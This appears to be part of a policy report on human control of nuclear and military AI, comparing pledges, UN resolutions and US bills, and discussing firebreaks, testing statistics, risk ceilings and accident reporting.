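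The content of the rules may matter more for preventing accidents than whether they are legally binding. A binding treaty that required only human control could still have allowed the Tornado shootdown, because a crew was in control. A voluntary rule against firing missiles into a safe corridor might have prevented it, if the battery had followed the rule. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not apply to a strike that people approved, like the one on the Minab school.

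## Human control requirements for nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over drones. Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a promise, but their promises are brief and cover different stages of the process from warning to launch.

### The American, British and French pledge

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States publicly promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that in mid-2021 he suggested ruling out AI for such decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. He thinks the commitment made it into the review partly because they had more pressing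 worries.

The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint pledge in a UN working paper the same year. They promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and advice that reach a leader. But the three governments did not say which actions are critical, or what an officer must do to count as involved. Shanahan points out that the pledge doesn't mention AI, but a promise of human control applies to any machine.

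The pledge is political, so a later government could drop it without breaking a law. The State Department put similar wording into a draft of its international declaration on responsible military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### The understanding between Biden and Xi

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement. The two governments included the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. The shared statement was still an achievement, because China rarely says anything about its nuclear policy.

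The sentence is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it leaves out the information behind a decision and the steps that carry it out. It is also unclear how many decisions the sentence covers. Vaddi imagines a president who approves one plan for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack their targets. The president would have decided to use force, but no person would have approved the individual strikes.

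Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy today. McGuire would probably support a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. He sees an argument that a clear rule is worth more than the small military advantage such weapons might bring.

### American law

Congress included a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. The statement doesn't ban any particular system.

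The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 text would go further. Liang reports that it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023. The word "detonation" is useful because a nuclear-armed underwater drone could travel for days after a person launched it, then detonate without a person deciding when. The word "any" suggests that the ban would apply to every launch in a war, not only the first. If passed, the bill would bind only the United States.

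### Russia and the other nuclear states

Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 understanding. It expressed general support for human control at the Geneva talks, and officers reportedly have a role in Perimeter, but neither fact establishes how much of the nuclear command chain Russia would let software run.

India's delegate told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan warned that AI could make existing problems worse without human control, but was referring to software that identifies targets.

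North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives its leader the decision to use nuclear weapons, but also calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether officers or software would carry out that strike. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and has no public doctrine for using them.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command. Member states demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

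The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

A government could vote against the resolution and still want humans to decide whether to launch its missiles. Britain, France and the United States all opposed it, although its text cites the British and French pledge and the Biden–Xi statement. They may have disliked its broad scope, or its opening claim that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons gives an absolute guarantee against their use. The US delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared the resolution would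 lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

General Assembly resolutions like this one don't bind states. The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the 2026 session, but the Assembly does not appear to have voted on a successor by early December. In that session's disarmament debate, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

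Conferences on the two main nuclear treaties did not produce a commitment from the nuclear-armed states either. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which all but a few countries have joined, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it left no agreed text on AI. On 4 December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

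The table compares what the main texts cover.

| Text | Warning and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Political pledge |
| US policy statement, fiscal 2025 | No | Implied | Yes | Policy set out in US law |
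| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not binding |
| Senate committee text, 2026 | No | Yes | Unclear | Binding on the US if enacted |

### A launch that satisfies the pledges

Suppose a model merges satellite and radar data and wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles. A duty officer sees nothing odd on the merged display and passes the warning on. An aide uses a language model to condense the response options to one page. The president, who has five minutes to decide, reads the page and personally orders a launch, which crews carry out by hand.

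This launch complies with the Biden–Xi statement and the Senate text because a person made the decision, and with the fiscal 2025 policy statement because people carried out the order. The 2022 pledge and the UN resolution also cover the earlier steps, but the officer and the aide took part in those, so a government could claim that it complied with both. Neither text requires the officer to see the satellite and radar data separately.

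*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) finds broad agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions need it. Governments also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning. A promise to limit AI in these systems could therefore cover warning satellites in the United States but not in China.

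A rule requiring a human to make the final launch decision is still worth having. It would forbid a fully automatic version of Perimeter and keep in place a person who might doubt a warning, as Petrov did in 1983. How much risk the rule removes depends on how an accidental launch is most likely to happen. As an example with invented numbers, if a leader launched on a false machine assessment once in 10,000 years on average, and a machine launched without an order once in 100,000 years, a rule that prevented every launch without an order would cut the total risk by only about 9%. The rule would reduce risk much more if governments were otherwise planning to automate the decision.

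McGuire opposes extending the rule to the whole nuclear command system. He calls the idea of keeping AI out of it "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful in early warning. Vaddi thinks faster detection could give a president more time. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but the extra time helps only if the warning is accurate or someone can find the mistake.

Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the example, the president would learn that a model had condensed the options, and could then ask for the originals. These might include an option the model had left out, but they would not reveal that the missiles didn't exist. Officers would need to compare the original satellite and radar data to discover that, so a stronger rule would require that they receive each separately.

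### A ban on AI in nuclear targeting

On 2 June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The Senate committee did not include the ban in its text.

The bill addresses a real danger. A model using old records might label a disused bunker beside a city as a command post, and a president with a few minutes to choose an attack plan could not check every target in it. The ban would be a small burden for fixed targets, because planners draw up most attack options long before a crisis and have time to check them by hand.

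Vaddi explains that if the United States isn't sure it has destroyed a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest, it may need to use two or three nuclear weapons on it. Suppose each weapon has an independent 60% chance of destroying the launcher. Three would then have a 94% chance. If better tracking raised each weapon's chance to 80%, two would have a 96% chance, and an attack on 50 launchers would take 100 weapons instead of 150. Vaddi also suggests that conventional weapons already circling nearby could destroy some launchers, so planners could reserve fewer nuclear weapons.

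Shanahan warns that AI able to track mobile launchers and submarines could make the state that owns them less confident that it could retaliate, and so tempt it to strike first. Gillibrand's ban would do little to restore that confidence if conventional forces could still use AI to track the launchers. It also would not prevent the mistaken launch in the example, which began with a false warning.

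### Limits by function

Governments could also set a different rule for each use of AI. Shanahan sees little risk in using AI for warhead design and safety. He considers language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and thinks AI agents, which can act across networks without human intervention, pose enormous risks. Rules based on his assessment might allow AI in research, keep language models out of crisis briefings and ban agents from nuclear networks.

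Separate rules for different tasks would avoid the main weakness of a blanket ban, which would treat a program that searches for cracks in old warheads the same as one that recommends a first strike. But a complete list of tasks would be difficult to write. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional systems feed information into them. If the limits applied only to officially nuclear equipment, a mistake in Maven could still reach the president through an intelligence report.

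### Automated firebreaks

A firebreak is an automatic block on a dangerous machine action. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on building firebreaks into command systems, to stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He does not specify how the firebreaks should be designed.

A simple version could be a program with fixed rules that sits between targeting software and the weapons it controls. Before each attack, it would compare the target's coordinates with a list of protected zones around a rival's warning radars, nuclear command posts and missile bases. If the target lay inside a zone, no weapon could fire until a senior commander lifted the block. A similar rule could stop battle-management software from reassigning a conventional strike to a submarine just off the rival's coast.

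Engineers could test such a program much more thoroughly than a model that learns from examples, but it would work only if the list were right. A government may not want to tell a rival which of its radars matter most, and could abuse the zones by hiding ordinary launchers in them. Commanders who had to lift the block 40 times a day might also stop thinking about each case.

Firebreaks would help mainly when automated conventional forces might damage nuclear forces by mistake. They would not stop a president from ordering a launch after a false warning, unless designers also let them block human orders. Few leaders would accept that, because a faulty firebreak could prevent them from retaliating.

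### More time to decide

If American policy had been to wait for the first warheads to land, the president in the example would have learned within half an hour that there was no attack. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That change would be an especially valuable safeguard because it would work whatever caused the false assessment, even if nobody had found the flaw in the software.

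Waiting to retaliate is much riskier for some countries than for others. Suppose that a large power has 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea. If an attack destroyed every silo, the country would still have 600 warheads. A small power that kept all of its 50 warheads in silos and lost 90% of them would have five left. Its leaders would therefore have a much stronger reason to fire before the enemy's missiles arrived.

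Some governments want to make a hasty launch physically impossible. Since 1998 India has promoted a UN resolution that favours de-alerting, which means making weapons slower to launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. De-alerting can fail in a crisis if two countries race to put their warheads back and each thinks the other is preparing to attack. A country could instead keep its missiles ready but promise not to fire until a nuclear weapon has exploded. That avoids the race, but a frightened leader could break the promise.

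AI could make leaders less willing to wait before launching nuclear weapons. If it helped an enemy find submarines, the large power could no longer count on its 600 warheads at sea. Su and colleagues warn that a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may launch on warning or automate more of its nuclear forces. States may also adopt more AI because they fear false negatives, in which a sensor misses a real attack. Protecting submarines and mobile launchers may therefore do more to preserve human control than another promise that humans will make the final decision.

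### Notification and crisis channels

Advance notice of a missile or rocket launch can keep it from causing alarm. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches. The notice has to reach radar operators, and Norway's notice of a 1995 research rocket launch did not reach Russia's. Governments could also announce exercises with large uncrewed fleets, which a rival's software might misclassify as preparations for war.

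A direct line between leaders is most useful after a real accident. If a drone attacks a warning radar by mistake, its owner can admit the error and ground similar drones before the rival responds. The rival can't tell from wreckage alone whether the attack was ordered or caused by a software error, but a prompt explanation backed by a visible halt gives it a reason to wait. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a related point from Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, who said that governments now have to track how complex software behaves as well as interpret one another's intentions.

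A call would help less with the 200 imaginary missiles. The other leader would deny launching them, but a leader who had launched real ones might say the same. The president would still need separate sensor data or enough time to see whether anything landed.

### Can anyone verify a pledge?

Inspectors could count missiles and bombers under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. Software is much harder to inspect. A program that recommends a launch may differ by only a few lines of code from one that orders it, and a government could change those lines after the inspectors left. Inspectors who read the code might also learn how to attack it. Vaddi notes that each country closely guards how it is building AI into its armed forces.

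Physical limits are easier to check than limits on software. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors can look for warheads on the missiles without reading any code, and putting the warheads back takes time. Governments could also show one another how their officers receive warnings, though a demonstration would not prove that they would use the same procedure in a crisis. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports from military officials. A country's own auditors could have access to secret systems, but its rivals would have to trust the auditors' reports.

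The temptation to cheat varies by rule. Most leaders would gain little by secretly letting a machine order a launch, because they would give up control of the decision. A leader who expected to die in the first strike might see more to gain. Limits on AI in warning and intelligence would be more tempting to break, since faster software could give a military advantage and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

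A promise to maintain human control may do some good even if nobody can verify it. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. A government with no such plans therefore has a reason to publish its rules and explain them in enough detail that a later change would be hard to hide from its own officers.

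## Testing, technical limits and accident reporting

Some safeguards work even when no operator notices an error. For example, a timer can shut down a drone, and software can reject a target record that nobody has checked for a year. These safeguards work best when they don't depend on the component that went wrong.

### Limits on area, time and target type

An area limit keeps a weapon that misidentifies objects away from places full of civilians. But drones often navigate by satellite, and an enemy can jam or falsify the signal, so a drone may cross the boundary while its software still locates it inside. A time limit relies on a clock, which is much harder to jam. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and shuts down after ten minutes can't get much more than 17 kilometres from its launch point, even if its navigation fails.

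Limits on target type are often weaker, because the same software that misidentifies targets also enforces the limit. If the software labels a tractor as a tank, an order to attack only tanks does not protect the tractor. A limit based on a different signal is more useful. The Harpy, for example, attacks radar transmitters, so it would ignore the tractor, but it might attack the radar at a civilian airport.

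Two Senate bills from June 2026 would write such limits into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would adopt the Pentagon directive's existing rule on time and area. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, by Adam Schiff, would also prohibit a weapon from widening its own limits without explicit human permission.

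### When a weapon loses contact

Under the HALO Act, a drone that lost contact with its operator could still attack targets the operator had already selected, but could not choose new ones. This would prevent a jammed drone from searching for targets on its own, but it would also make jamming a more effective defence for the enemy. Commanders whose drones kept failing to attack because of the restriction would want to disable it.

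The drone also needs somewhere to go when it loses contact. Flying home can be dangerous, because if 50 drones lose contact at once and return together, their own side's air defences may mistake them for an attack.

When nuclear forces lose contact with the leadership, the safe response is to hold fire. Perimeter, however, reportedly treats lost contact as one of the conditions for starting its launch procedure. A failed cable can also cut contact, so a system that treats lost contact as evidence of attack also needs evidence that the same failure could not produce.

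### Expiry dates and independent sources

Expiry dates on target records address errors like the one at Minab. If nobody had verified a site in the past 90 days, software could block an attack on it until an analyst renewed the record. The limit might vary by target, from a few minutes for a mobile missile launcher to a year for a bunker.

This rule would have flagged the school's record, but might not have saved the school. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry, and each review could have renewed it. Staff with 900 expired records and one day to clear them might also renew them all without checking. Requiring a recent image with each renewal would make this harder, and in the Minab case the image would have shown a reviewer the football pitch and painted walls.

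Recent data can still be wrong, and a second source can catch the error if the two sources fail independently. Engineers can test this by counting how often both fail together. If a camera and a radar each misjudge one vehicle in 100, independent errors should coincide about once in 10,000 vehicles. If they coincide once in 200, half of each sensor's errors are shared, so each can catch only half of the other's errors instead of 99%.

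### Refusing unfamiliar input

Software can also leave an object unclassified if it looks unlike the training examples. One method measures how far the object's features are from those of the examples, and the weapon holds fire if the distance is too great. This is a defence against distribution shift, such as when the first snow of winter changes how objects look.

The method fails when the features are misleading. If a recogniser identifies tanks by their long barrels, the method may not flag a tractor towing a long pipe as unfamiliar. With a very strict setting, it flags almost everything in smoke, and a crew whose weapon is repeatedly blocked from firing may turn the check off.

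A real nuclear attack would be unfamiliar to any missile-warning model, so software that suppressed every unfamiliar alarm might suppress a real one. A safer system would flag data it can't classify and show officers the original sensor readings.

### Staged deployment and shutdown

An army can limit the damage from a shared flaw by releasing a new system in stages. If the flaw makes every drone attack the wrong target, sending out 10 drones first instead of 1,000 limits the wrongful attacks to 10. This helps only if the early stage includes the conditions that trigger the flaw. A month of flights over the desert is weak evidence of how the drones will behave in a city. A government at war will also be tempted to skip stages.

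A tool can also end up being used for riskier work without anyone deciding that it should be. A command might adopt software to sort satellite pictures and gradually start using it to rank targets. The Federation of American Scientists suggests requiring a new review, new tests and new authorisation before a support tool is used for a more sensitive nuclear task.

Shutting down a system limits the harm after someone notices a failure. If one drone attacks a bus, its owner can ground every drone running the same software version. But the order may not reach them, and a drone that destroys itself may leave no sign that anything went wrong. An army that runs the same program on all its air-defence launchers can't switch it off during a missile attack. Keeping a different system ready would make shutdown a realistic choice, though this takes money and training time.

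### Why tests cannot rule out rare failures

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a system has a failure rate of p per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, they would see no failures less than 5% of the time.

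| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years |

If one failure occurs during testing, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

The rule assumes the trials are independent. If a drone photographs each of 30 lorries 100 times, the testers have 3,000 pictures but may have learned little more than they would have from 30.

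The trials must also represent real use. Suppose a recogniser passes 300,000 trials in clear weather without a failure, which puts its failure rate there below 1 in 100,000. If 1% of its real work is in snow, where it fails one time in ten, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000. The trials accurately measured its performance in clear weather but did not cover snow, where nearly all its failures occur.

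A computer might run three million simulated trials overnight, and the Coons–Reed bill would require automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". A failure in simulation gives engineers a useful lead, but a clean record is much weaker evidence because it covers only situations that the simulation's designers thought to include. Comparing the simulation with field trials helps, but a few hundred field trials can't show that the simulation is accurate about one-in-a-million events.

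Enemies also change what a weapon encounters. If crews begin hiding rocket launchers under farm tarpaulins, engineers may retrain the recognition software to look for tarpaulins, and the weapon may then attack covered hay wagons. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools the software can paint it on every vehicle, so a failure that occurred once in a million random tests can become routine.

A model needs to be tested again after each software update, because retraining can change its response to any input, including those it used to handle correctly. Engineers can rerun old tests quickly, but a model that they have repeatedly adjusted to pass the same tests may do worse on new ones. At 100 field trials a day, a team would need a month per update to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If updates arrived every two weeks, the team could not finish testing one before the next arrived.

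The Coons–Reed bill would require new tests after changes, to check that critical safety features still work. But an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A new version that differs by a few lines of code or a few thousand training images might look similar but behave very differently.

Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo saying the bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill's text gives no figure for this threshold, but would let the defense secretary exempt a weapon from continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. The comparison is reasonable, but if supervised weapons rarely fail, showing that an unsupervised one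 fails less often could take many thousands of trials.

### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan's idea of a ceiling on the risk of accidental nuclear launch comes from the regulation of American nuclear power plants. At first, regulators mainly required safety equipment, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study estimated those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark of less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of a large radioactive release from a reactor.

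A benchmark of this kind specifies a result and leaves the method open. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. In nuclear command, one state might meet the benchmark by keeping AI out of its warning system and another by adding independent checks. This flexibility could suit rivals who would never agree on a common design.

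Saltini and Pan don't derive their example limit of 1 in 10 million per year. One way to set a limit is to start from expected deaths. If an accidental nuclear war would kill 100 million people, a probability of 1 in 10 million per year amounts to 10 expected deaths a year, or about 90 if all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the limit. Many people would want a stricter limit than one based only on expected deaths, because a nuclear war could also destroy whole societies.

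Estimating the probability is much harder than choosing the limit. The nine nuclear-armed states have held their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without an accidental nuclear launch. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only rates above about 1 in 170 per country per year. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 10 million from experience would take a combined 30 million years without an accidental launch.

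Analysts would therefore have to multiply the probabilities that each safeguard fails, and the result depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. In the earlier example of false threat data, assuming independence changed the estimate from once in a thousand years to once in a million years. A government that wanted to approve a new system could assume independence, and secrecy would prevent outsiders from objecting.

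Reactor regulators face a milder version of this problem. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a large release, but that record alone rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. The rest of the case for their safety comes from models, though engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times, and the operators of many plants share their experience. Nuclear command systems, by contrast, are secret and few, and their software may change every year. Even reactor models can miss a single cause of several failures, such as the tsunami that disabled most of the backup generators at Fukushima in 2011.

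Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that regulators therefore kept some fixed requirements and layers of backup equipment. States could likewise keep the rule that a person decides on a nuclear launch, and use these methods to find weaknesses that the rule doesn't address.

The calculation is useful even though nobody can know the true number. An estimate that exceeds the limit even under assumptions that favor the design is a strong reason to reject it. An estimate below the limit is a much weaker reason to accept the design, because the analysts may have overlooked a way it could fail. Comparing the risks of two systems is also easier than estimating the absolute risk of either. Engineers could run old and new warning software on the same archived sensor data and see which raises more false alarms, without knowing how likely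 either is to start a war.

### Assessing AI in nuclear command

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common procedure for judging AI in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up when working with realistic military data, and would attack the system to see how the software and its operators respond. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would carry out the assessments, using a framework written mainly by defence and nuclear-weapons agencies.

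Strategic Command knows the work best, but it would be assessing systems that it would also use and may already want. The proposal gives no role to the Pentagon's operational test office, which tests equipment under realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy it. Including that office would make the assessments more credible.

American nuclear command has more than 200 components, and so more than 19,900 possible pairs. Testing each component alone would miss failures caused by two of them interacting, the kind of accident Perrow described. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. A model's success at summarising reports is therefore poor evidence that it can interpret a missile warning. The participants favoured testing the operators and the software together.

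### More testing with less money

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The Senate committee's text for 2027 would go further by making the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. Congress may not accept the cut, and the armed services do much of their own testing. But if the cut goes through, the office would have a new set of difficult systems to test with a third of its money, and would probably have to rely more on simulations and on tests run by the services that want the weapons. The Coons–Reed bill, like the directive, exempts supervised weapons that stop sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects, not people.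 The bill's extra tests would therefore probably not cover a new system like Patriot.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, puts more weight on speed. It sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. This goal does not apply to software built for a single weapon, but staff could use a model from a shared platform to summarise intelligence for a strike. The draft calls for security reviews and compliance with existing test rules, which may be hard to do properly in 30 days.

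### Reporting accidents and near misses

The House and Senate armed services committees have both proposed a central Pentagon system for recording AI incidents. The Senate version would cover failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Liang. The more detailed House draft would require staff and contractors to promptly report any case in which an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or could foreseeably have caused serious harm. An official would look for patterns and issue warnings. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before it continued to use the AI system.

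Aviation shows why reports of near misses need to be shared. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Partly in response, the American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The analyst's note about the Minab school similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

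Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes the lessons for every airline. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

The House Armed Services Committee draft partly follows this approach. It emphasises reporting without punishment and would bar retaliation against anyone "on the basis of that report alone". But reports would go to a Pentagon official instead of a separate agency, and the draft contains no commitment to waive the penalty for the mistake itself. An analyst who nearly approved a strike on a school could therefore reasonably fear that reporting it would end their career.

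A commander who recklessly killed civilians should not get full immunity. Aviation protects people who report near misses but still conducts ordinary investigations after deaths, and the same compromise could work for military AI. It would give analysts a reason to report mistakes early, when admitting them has few consequences.

Near misses can be harder to spot in targeting than in aviation. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually finds out, but an analyst who approves the wrong building may never learn of it. The easiest errors to collect are those that reviewers catch. If software gets 10 targets out of 1,000 wrong and reviewers stop nine, an automatic log of rejected targets would record nine errors for every wrongful strike. Engineers could learn from those nine, though the error that reviewers missed might be of a different kind. They would also need to know how often each system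 was used, since 30 reports about a widely used drone may be less worrying than three about a rarely used one.

Secrecy hinders accident reporting more in armed forces than in airlines. A report that a recogniser mistakes a certain pattern for a tank would help an enemy fool it, so the Pentagon has good reason to restrict such details. But if it restricts them too tightly, another unit or an ally may repeat the accident. The House draft would protect classified information and require unclassified yearly reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031, with an optional secret annex. Cleared engineers across the armed forces could share the technical details, and the public could see the number of incidents and the corrections made. Outsiders would still depend on the Pentagon's willingness to report its own failures, and it has not yet published its findings on Minab.
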